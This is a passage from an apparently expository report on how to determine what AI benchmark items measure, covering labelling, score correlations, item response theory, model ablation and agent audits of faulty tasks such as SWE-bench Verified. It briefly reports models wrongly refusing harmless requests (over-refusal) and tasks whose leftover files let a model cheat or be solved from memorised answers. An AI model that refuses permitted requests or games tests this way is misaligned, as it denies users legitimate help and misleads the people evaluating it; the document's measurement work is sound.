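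Clustering can turn up categories that nobody would have planned. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) divides prompts from a harmlessness training dataset into ten topics. The workers who wrote the prompts were supposed to provoke harmful answers, but one topic was "Irrelevant", for prompts unlikely to do so. A fixed list of harms might have forced those prompts into the nearest category.

Clustering can't find a missing topic by itself, because every cluster is made up of existing items. To notice that a safety suite has nothing on evading oversight, someone has to compare the clusters with a list of topics from another source.

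### Fixed categories or free queries

The strongest argument for fixed categories is that they give counts. A search returns 20 or 1,000 items without showing how many it missed, whereas labelling every item gives a count for each category, even the empty ones. Two teams that use the same labels can compare their suites, and a team can repeat the count next year to see whether a gap has closed.

Labels also make it easy to break scores down by category. In BenchHub, 29.5% of pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science and on the category for art and sports. Other researchers can reuse the labels too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, uses ADeLe's grades to help predict when a model will fail. A list of categories drawn up by someone else, such as a regulator, also leaves a developer less room to choose categories that make its own model look good. The BenchHub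 team warns that people could misuse custom selections in this way.

Free queries are useful because a fixed list of labels may not cover what the user wants to find. Probably none of the systems above has a label for writing functions in Go. Even if one did, someone else would have defined it, and it might include the multiple-choice syntax questions that the team wants to leave out. Fixed lists also put some items under misleading labels, as when factual questions were filed under hallucination because no other label was available.

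The choice is less stark than it used to be, because a team can treat its own query as a new category and have a model check every item against it. For 70,000 items of about 1,000 tokens each, the model would process 70 million tokens. This takes far more computation than comparing embeddings, but it needs no human readers, and a low ranking can't cause a relevant item to be missed.

The main difficulty is false positives. Suppose the suite has 50 Go items. The model recognises 45 of them, and wrongly labels 0.5% of the other 69,950 items, or about 350. The team gets 395 items labelled "Go", of which only 11% are about Go. In principle it can correct the count with a standard formula:

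true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, this gives 50 items, but it gives 128 if the team believes the false-positive rate is 0.4% instead of 0.5%. People would have to check tens of thousands of items to tell those two rates apart with any confidence.

For a rare category, reading every item the model assigned to it is much easier than reading the whole suite. At 8.5 seconds each, the 395 items labelled as Go take one person just under an hour, compared with about 165 hours for the suite. The team then knows it has 45 genuine Go items, and can plant other Go items to estimate how many the model missed.

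## Inferring what items test from how models score

Searches and labels both rely on an item's text, which can be a poor guide to the ability the item tests. Suppose one item asks which keyword starts a concurrent function in Go, and another asks for a Go program whose concurrent parts never block one another. A search for Go concurrency should find both, and a labelling system would probably put them in the same category. But a model that has memorised the documentation could pass the first and fail the second.

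Models' scores are also evidence of what items test. If two items test the same ability, models that pass one should tend to pass the other. If many models pass only the first and many others pass only the second, the items probably require different abilities, even if they look alike.

### BenchBrowser's ranking test

Diddee and colleagues used model rankings to test convergent validity. For use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, such as riddles, they used that benchmark as the reference set and the items BenchBrowser retrieved for the same use case as a second set. Eight open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered both sets. Each item kept its source benchmark's scoring method, and a model's score on each set was its average over the items.

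Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Suppose the reference set ranks four models A, B, C, D, and the retrieved set ranks them A, C, D, B. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models and disagree on two (B and C, B and D), so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

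Rankings from small sets are unreliable. A score on 20 items can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so models of similar strength may swap places by chance. Diddee and colleagues therefore calculated two values for each use case, averaged over 50 random samples:

- tau between the ranking on the retrieved items and the ranking on an equally large sample of the reference set
- tau between the ranking on such a sample and the ranking on the whole reference set

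The second value shows how much agreement to expect from a set of that size. If it is 0.8 and the first is 0.3, the difference of 0.5 needs an explanation other than size. The comparison slightly favours the reference set, because only one of the two rankings in the second value comes from a small sample. This bias is probably minor, because Diddee and colleagues also compared small reference samples with each other and found nearly as much agreement for most use cases.

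The results varied widely. For some use cases the retrieved items ranked the models much as the reference set did, while for others tau was close to zero or negative. On questions about the Hindu religion, the best models on BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task fell almost to the bottom on the items retrieved from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks models to choose a plausible continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues read the items behind such reversals and named three causes:

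- **A change of format or scoring.** The BIG-bench item asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The HellaSwag item is the start of a how-to article about learning about ancient Hinduism, and a model could continue it sensibly while knowing little about Hindu gods.
- **Different versions of a skill.** For "solving puzzles", one item lists a row of objects on a desk, one of them a puzzle, and asks how many non-gold ones lie to the right of the pencil. Another comes from a user who has never done a crossword and wants help.
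- **A change of context.** For "writing programs", HumanEval asks for a function, while an InfoBench item describes a candidate who has found an algorithm during a coding interview.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading examples. Diddee and colleagues did not, for instance, keep the questions fixed and change only the scoring.

Their set-up could also have caused some of the disagreement. They included a use case if people's mean relevance rating was at least 0.5, so half the items in a retrieved set could be irrelevant. They searched with five descriptions of each use case and, according to their appendix, scored each model on the items retrieved by whichever description gave it the highest score. Two models could therefore have answered different items, which might change their order even if every item tested the same ability. A better test would score all eight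 models on the same items, using only those that people rated fully relevant.

### Rankings on 48 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks with at most 1,000 items from each. They grouped the benchmarks by the construct each is supposed to measure. Seventeen were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for aspects of safety such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

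The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended too much on whether models gave answers in the expected format. In one of these, bAbI, their prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all of them. A reader would say that those items test finding a route, but a model could answer them correctly only by disobeying the prompt.

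Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, based on their rankings of the models. If the construct names are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree well with each other and less well with a knowledge benchmark.

Capability benchmarks passed only the first half of this test. They agreed well with other benchmarks for the same capability but, leaving out summarisation, agreed just as well on average with benchmarks for other capabilities. A "reasoning" score therefore added little to what a "knowledge" score already showed about how the models ranked.

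Safety benchmarks often gave conflicting results even when they were meant to measure the same construct. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same construct was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and some pairs of benchmarks on refusal, on bias or on detecting unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore make its model look better or worse on "bias" by choosing a different benchmark.

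Scores on one pair of safety constructs, refusal and over-refusal, did relate as the benchmark designers intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because refusal benchmarks couldn't detect when a model wrongly rejects harmless requests. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42.

### The effect of the scoring format

Scores on two benchmarks may also correlate because the benchmarks have the same format. Desai and colleagues tested this on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats they distinguished were multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key, and free answers rated by an LLM judge. In a regression predicting the correlation between two benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.138 for a shared construct and 0.275 for a shared format.

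When format meant only whether a benchmark uses an LLM judge, it had a coefficient of 0.526 and construct no longer predicted agreement. This result depends on very few cases, because construct and format overlap heavily in the sample. About eight of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The main exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal tests with a judge. That case is informative, but the estimate would be far more secure with more benchmarks that test the same construct in different formats.

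The bias benchmarks provide separate evidence that benchmark design affects scores. Some of them report one score for gender and another for race. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between gender scores from different benchmarks. We would expect the opposite if models had a general tendency towards gender bias.

### Why BBQ accuracy follows reasoning

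Scores can cast doubt on a label that looks obvious from the text, as they do with BBQ, the test of social bias in question answering. In a passage quoted by Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are "Not answerable", "John" and "Maria". The passage doesn't say who is strong, so the correct answer is "Not answerable".

A keyword search, a semantic search or a person skimming the items would probably file this one under gender bias. A model that associates men with strength may answer "John", but so may a model that fails to notice that the passage lacks the information. BBQ's accuracy score counts both errors the same way. BBQ also includes items in which the passage gives the answer, and careful reading is enough to get those right.

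To test whether BBQ accuracy belongs with reasoning, Desai and colleagues calculated

relabelling statistic = (average correlation with reasoning benchmarks) − (average correlation with other bias benchmarks)

using the size of each correlation and ignoring its sign. A positive value means that reasoning is the better fit. For BBQ accuracy it was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The same test on an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench, gave values between −0.62 and −0.52 for three capabilities, so the method does not reassign every safety benchmark to a capability.

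The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results of the other bias benchmarks conflict with one another. Even a very good test of bias might correlate poorly with them as a group and better with reasoning. The conclusion is convincing because the item's text suggests a reason for the correlation.

This matters because developers rely on the score. OpenAI used BBQ accuracy as its only bias benchmark when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. BBQ also has a bias score, which developers report less often. If one model is more accurate than another, it could be less biased, better at reading or both.

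### One ability or two

Rankings use only each model's total score. Desai and colleagues also compared 37 benchmarks through the results on individual items, using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and if one unit lower, 27%.

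For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, first using a single ability per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each. If a single ability predicts the hidden results equally well, the two benchmarks don't distinguish different strengths in these models. If separate abilities predict better, some models must be relatively good at one benchmark and relatively bad at the other. A difference in difficulty alone doesn't produce this result, because the formula already accounts for item difficulty.

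They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much AUC rose with separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on reasoning and one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
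| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| Two on the same safety construct, all constructs | 0.032 |
| One on refusal and one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more from each other than a reasoning benchmark did from a knowledge benchmark. This agrees with the rankings, but all the gains are small.

The two methods gave conflicting results for some pairs of benchmarks. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, ranked models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57, but modeling a separate ability for each benchmark improved prediction by 0.063. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models similarly even when the item results show different strengths. Desai and colleagues treat neither method as decisive for a single pair.

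The formula assumes that all the items in a benchmark depend on one ability, so it can't show which items differ from the rest.

### Items that stronger models fail

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the same formula to find suspicious items. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score, and derive what this practice assumes:

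1. If the total score contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, it can't matter which items the model got right.
2. This is possible only if the items differ in nothing but difficulty, which leads to the formula above, known as the Rasch model.
3. A model with more ability then has a better chance on every item, so success on one item should never make success on another less likely.

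An item that correlates negatively with the others breaks this rule. Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the rest and had people with relevant expertise check the 50 most suspicious in each. Up to 84% of the flagged items in a benchmark were faulty. Many of the faults had nothing to do with the question. For example, one GSM8K item asks for the price of some popsicles and ice creams, and the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A separate check of the first 100 GSM8K items found that about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading, so the share of flagged GSM8K items that are faulty should be compared with a baseline of about 30%.

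Some flagged items rewarded the wrong ability. For example, a prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. The item is supposed to test whether a model avoids negative stereotypes, but models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. This problem is easy to miss without reading the models' answers.

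Truong and colleagues show that an item can have a negative correlation without being faulty if the benchmark measures several abilities and the item depends on a different mixture of them from the rest. However, the method would probably not pick out a few Go items in a Python benchmark. Models that write good Python usually write good Go too, so the correlation would be positive.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, track how success on each item changes from weaker to stronger models. They rank six models by overall benchmark score and collect 20 answers to each item from each model. On a typical useful item, the weaker models fail and the stronger ones succeed, and the method records where the change occurs and how abrupt it is. This shows which models the item can distinguish. In PopQA, a trivia benchmark, 62% of items showed no overall improvement from the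 weakest to the strongest of the six Qwen3 models, so those items did little to distinguish the models.

The method also flags items on which stronger models do worse. In one GSM8K item, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM. He staples 15 × 4 × 30 = 1,800 reports in those 15 hours, but the answer key lists 360, which would be right if he had stopped at 11:00 AM. Out of 20 answers per model, the numbers marked correct were 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0, from the weakest model to the strongest. The three strongest models scored zero because they answered 1,800 every time.

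The number of items the method flags depends on the models used. In GSM8K, it flagged 3.8% of items with models from one family, Qwen2.5, and 28.1% with models from several families. In GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions, it flagged between 48% and 58%. It is unlikely that half of GPQA is faulty. A weak model that doesn't know an answer may still choose the same option nearly every time, and with four options it will be right on about a quarter of such items. Twenty repeated answers then make a lucky guess look like knowledge, and a stronger model that chooses another option appears to do worse on the item. Hu and colleagues use the flags only to decide which items people should inspect.

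### Disabling parts of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, take a more direct approach. They damage the parts of a model that seem to support a certain ability, then check which benchmarks suffer. They define ten abilities, including deduction, recall of facts and reasoning about time, and proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten reviewers, shown a sample, matched questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.
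2. The researchers estimate how much each of the tested model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, affects its results on those questions.
3. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero.
4. They run the damaged model on ten benchmarks and compare it with the original.

The result is an impact score:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

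An impact of 1 means the damage removed all of the model's advantage over guessing, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative value means the damaged model did better.

In Llama-3.1-8B, several benchmarks depended on unexpected abilities. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, but its impact was 0.033 for reasoning about time and 0.019 for deduction. On GSM8K, removing the weights for factual recall (0.091) did more harm than removing those for quantitative reasoning (0.060). This is odd because grade-school word problems require few facts, but the weights chosen for factual recall may also support many other abilities. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen weights would help show how much of the loss is general damage.

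The published impact scores also don't match the accuracies that Kim and colleagues report. On NQ-Open, a general question-answering benchmark, accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0% after they removed the weights for recalling details from a passage. Guessing scores zero on NQ-Open, so the impact should be 0.33, but the published value is 0.088. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore unsafe. Comparisons between abilities within a benchmark may still be sound, since two abilities rank in the same order by the reported accuracies as by the published impacts.

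The method does not settle the earlier dispute about WinoGrande. The benchmark's impact scores were 0.034 for finding patterns, 0.020 for common sense and slightly below zero for understanding relationships between entities. If the original model got 75% of the two-option items right, an impact of 0.020 is a drop of half a percentage point, which is too small to show whether filling in "roof" or "fence" takes common sense.

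### General ability and missing items

The biggest difficulty in interpreting scores is that some models are better at almost everything. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Scores on unrelated benchmarks can correlate in the same way when the AI models tested differ in size. If two benchmarks measure unrelated skills but each correlates 0.8 with general ability, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

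The open models in Desai and colleagues' study range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so general ability probably accounts for much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge scores. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove its effect, and suggest doing so by subtracting the part of each benchmark's scores that follows the main pattern common to all of them. Until someone does this, their results show that the two kinds of benchmark rank these models alike, but not that the items require the same skills. Using models of similar strength, as Diddee and colleagues did, lets differences in particular skills affect the ranking more, but it also makes the ranking more sensitive to chance.

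Low correlations are ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for assessing newborn babies, which adds up five signs. The signs need not correlate with one another, and a low correlation is no reason to drop one. "Safety" may be the same kind of construct. A model can protect private data and still give biased answers, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is badly made.

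Collecting the scores takes a lot of computation. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, and Hu and colleagues used 200 to 250 GPU-hours for their experiments. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. They took theirs from an existing public collection, and analysing a benchmark of about 1,000 items then took a minute. Published results can also reduce the computation needed for the other methods, and SkillEval already uses them to estimate models' skills. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the rankings.

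Scores on a suite's existing items can't reveal a facet that none of them test, so if a suite has no Go items, running more models on it produces no results for Go. To judge whether that gap matters, a team could find or write some Go items and run several models on both those and the suite's Python items. If the models rank in the same order on both sets, the Python score is a reasonable basis for choosing between those models, although it doesn't show how often the chosen model will get Go items right.

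## Agents that inspect whole tasks

The instructions are only a small part of many newer benchmark items. A coding or computer-use task also includes files to work on, an environment (the software and settings the model works in) and tests that the model never sees. Those tests determine what counts as success, so someone who has read only the instructions may not know what the item measures.

### What the instructions leave out

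In Terminal-Bench 2's install-windows-3.11 task, the model is told to set up QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, so that other programs can send it key presses. QEMU offers several ways to do this, including network connections and sockets, which are files that programs use to exchange messages. The hidden test tries only a socket at "/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock". The instructions mention neither a socket nor that path, so a model could follow them perfectly and still fail.

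Tests can also check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. One task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new behaviour. Someone who labelled the task from its description would record a requirement that the tests don't check.

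The post also describes a task from Flipt, a project written in Go, that involves an operator called "is not one of". The tests were written when a bug made this operator behave exactly like "is one of", and they still require the wrong result, so a correct solution fails.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to find faults of this kind. A user gives it a benchmark's name and web address, and two agents do the rest:

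1. A collecting agent downloads the code and data, works out what counts as one task, and writes a program that makes a record for each task. The record holds the instructions, the expected answer, notes on the scoring, and the locations of the tests, the reference solution (the benchmark's own answer) and other files.
2. An auditing agent opens these files with ordinary command-line tools and compares them. It starts a new session for each task, so one audit can't influence the next.

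The auditing agent reports each defect with its severity, the files that show it and a suggested correction. There are three kinds of defect:

- **Instruction:** the instructions are ambiguous, misleading or incomplete, as with the missing socket path.
- **Environment:** the files or software conflict with the instructions. For example, a task might tell the model to inspect a project's history with Git when Git isn't installed.
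- **Evaluation:** the tests reject good solutions or accept bad ones, or the answer key is wrong. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, asks what kind of place a painting was made for. The key has "royal palace", but the painting is Fra Angelico's fresco for a convent in Florence.

To judge severity, the agent imagines giving only the instructions to five competent developers. A defect is minor if they could, with some effort, work out what the tests require, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough. A clear but very difficult task has no defect.

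The audit has two modes. In static mode, the agent reads only the task, so this mode needs no model results, unlike the statistical flags in the previous section. In trajectory mode, the agent also reads a recorded run, including the tested model's actions and the test output.

### How common the defects are

The audit of 34,285 tasks, mentioned in the first section, used static mode. It found major defects in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major defects was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%).

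The safety figure needs some caution because one of the 22 "benchmarks" in that group, BenchmarkCards, appears to be the documentation template from the section on dataset cards, not a test. The agent found major defects in 197 of the 200 BenchmarkCards "tasks". Without BenchmarkCards, the safety figure is 39.2%.

People reviewed 56 of the major findings (an appendix gives 54). They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. However, these findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none dedicated to safety or medicine, so the review provides no direct evidence about those two groups, which had the highest rates.

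Wang and colleagues estimated the agent's recall using corrections that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently. These corrections fixed 21 defects of the kinds the audit looks for. The agent identified 14 of them exactly (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. The defects it missed included leftover files that let a model cheat.

That recall applies to trajectory mode. Where Wang and colleagues ran both modes, static mode gave a major rating to an average of only 53% of what trajectory mode rated major. They treat this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means an audit without recorded runs may miss about half of the serious problems the runs would reveal.

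### One prompt instead of an agent

A little earlier, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which does a similar job with one call to a model. The prompt contains the task's instructions, reference solution, tests and a description of the environment, and tells the model to check them against one another in a fixed order. In one chemistry task, BenchGuard found that the instructions require SMILES codes, which represent the structure of molecules as text, while the tests check for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

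BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit can be compared on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had corrected 24 faults in 17 of these tasks. When both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, BenchGuard exactly identified 13 of the faults and Auto Benchmark Audit 15. On another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of 12 known faults. This result is weaker evidence about recall, because the 12 faults came from BenchGuard's own audits.

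An agent with tools therefore had only a small advantage on these tasks. Its advantage may be larger on tasks that involve a whole software project, but Tu and colleagues leave those tasks for future work.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects and checks a model's solution with the tests that accompanied the original fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

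This was a thorough and expensive review, but it still missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a strong model had trouble with these tasks. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

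In one of the faulty tasks, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the description. Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three. Searching the descriptions would not reveal the other two. Auto Benchmark Audit, which did not have access to OpenAI's post, also flagged both tasks as having major defects.

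OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. A model may solve such a task from memory instead of through programming skill, and no one could tell this from the task's files.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit that it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents that could run the tests and explore the project then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the tasks picked out by the filter.

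The table compares OpenAI's counts with those from Wang and colleagues' static audit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Static audit: major defects | Static audit: any defect | OpenAI's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 57 | About 82, from 138 tasks reviewed |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 227 | 200 (agents and a researcher), 249 (engineers) |

OpenAI's engineers found at least about four times as many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified as the static audit rated as having major defects. The standards differ, so some tasks that the engineers rejected may have only minor defects by the audit's definition. But the low rate of major defects in coding may also be partly due to defects that the agent missed.

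### Blind spots that models share

An auditing agent may misunderstand a task in the same way as the models that take the test. For example, leading models may all pass a task with an ambiguous description because they happen to choose the meaning that the tests require. An auditor based on a similar model may not notice the ambiguity, although a human developer might. The large audit relied on one model, Claude Opus 4.7.

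Memorised answers could have the same effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised when the project introduced the parameter. An auditor that had memorised the same detail might conclude that any competent developer could work out the name.

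Tu and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether different models miss the same faults. Five models individually identified between 33% and 54% of the 24 faults in BIXBench. If their misses were independent, the chance that all five would miss a given fault is

0.54 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.46 × 0.67 ≈ 0.05

If the models' errors were independent, about one fault in 24 would be missed by every model, but no model exactly identified four of them. Using several models therefore helped less than expected, though the numbers are small and some faults may be harder to find than others.

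Human reviewers also miss faults. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution drops two samples, which the instructions don't mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert reviewers did not record it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the engineers were better at noticing tests that check too little. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. This fault matters to anyone who wants to know what an item tests, because a model can pass such a task without having the skill the task describes.

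### Defects without labels

Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard record only the defects in a task, so they leave out what a sound task tests. An auditing agent that finds no defect is instructed to return an empty list. The agent may have read a Go project, its tests and its reference solution, but its findings will not include the fact that the task requires Go.

Benchmarks often leave out this information. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) reports that only four of seven benchmarks give the programming language for each task, and only two give the difficulty. Some developers do label their tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, uses 36 different capability tags across its 555 tasks, and 133 of the tasks have more than one tag.

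Other researchers have had a model add labels afterwards. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps tasks from many agent benchmarks to a list of work skills and finds that the tasks cover 85.4% of the list. But the model is given only the instructions, so it would count the registration task as evidence of a behaviour that the tests never check. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), a model is prompted to list up to eight reusable skills per task, excluding mere formatting demands, but the prompt has no field for recording which of those skills the tests check.

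The reference solution is another source of evidence. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, used it to describe 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three scales:

- Spread is how widely the change extends across a project's files and directories.
- Novelty is lines added / (lines added + lines removed), so a change that adds 80 lines and removes 20 scores 0.8.
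- Centrality combines how complex the affected code is, how much other code is connected to it and how often it has changed recently.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the scales. Three of the benchmarks are supposed to test adding features, but one selects changes that add new functions or classes, another selects only changes to existing functions, and the third deletes working code and asks the model to restore it. A team could compare these profiles with its own past changes to find the most similar benchmark. However, the scales describe the change rather than the ability it requires, so a long new comment counts as novelty just as a new algorithm does.

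*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) compares tasks by the sequence of tools that solves them, so two differently worded requests count as similar if they need the same tools in the same order. *Skill Coverage* (2026) uses recorded runs of 87 tasks to judge which parts of the agents' written guides the tasks put to use. Such labels depend on what a particular agent did, and another agent might solve the same task differently.

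In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of coding tasks better when they used the tests, reference solution and project files as well as the description. A task's difficulty is not the same as the ability it tests, but the result suggests that an index based only on descriptions leaves out a good deal of useful information.

### What an audit could add to an index

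An auditing agent already reads most of what a good index would need. Its instructions could require it to record, for every task:

- the programming language and tools that a solution needs
- each requirement in the instructions, and whether the tests check it
- anything the tests require that the instructions omit
- any defects

The Go team could then find the Flipt task even if its description didn't mention Go, and see that its tests reward the wrong answer. The team could also exclude tasks that have Go files but whose solutions don't change them.

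The cost depends on the method. These figures are for finding defects, and recording more about each task would add to them.

| Method | Cost per task | Cost for 70,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard with Gemini 3.0 Flash | $0.01 | about $740 |
| BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.12 | about $8,400 |
| BenchGuard with five models | $0.29 | about $20,000 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.60 | about $42,000 |

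Agent inspection is the most expensive method, but few suites would need it for every item, because an ordinary multiple-choice question has no hidden files to inspect. Inspecting all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $210, or $0.42 per task. That is less than the average cost of running one agent on the benchmark, which Ge and colleagues put at $350 to $500.

The labels would need checking, since nobody has measured how accurately these agents describe sound tasks. If a task has a working reference solution, the agent can check the label without relying on a model's opinion of the tests, by breaking one required behaviour in the solution and rerunning them. In the registration task, it would make an email address compulsory. If the tests still pass, they do not check for registration without one, regardless of the description.
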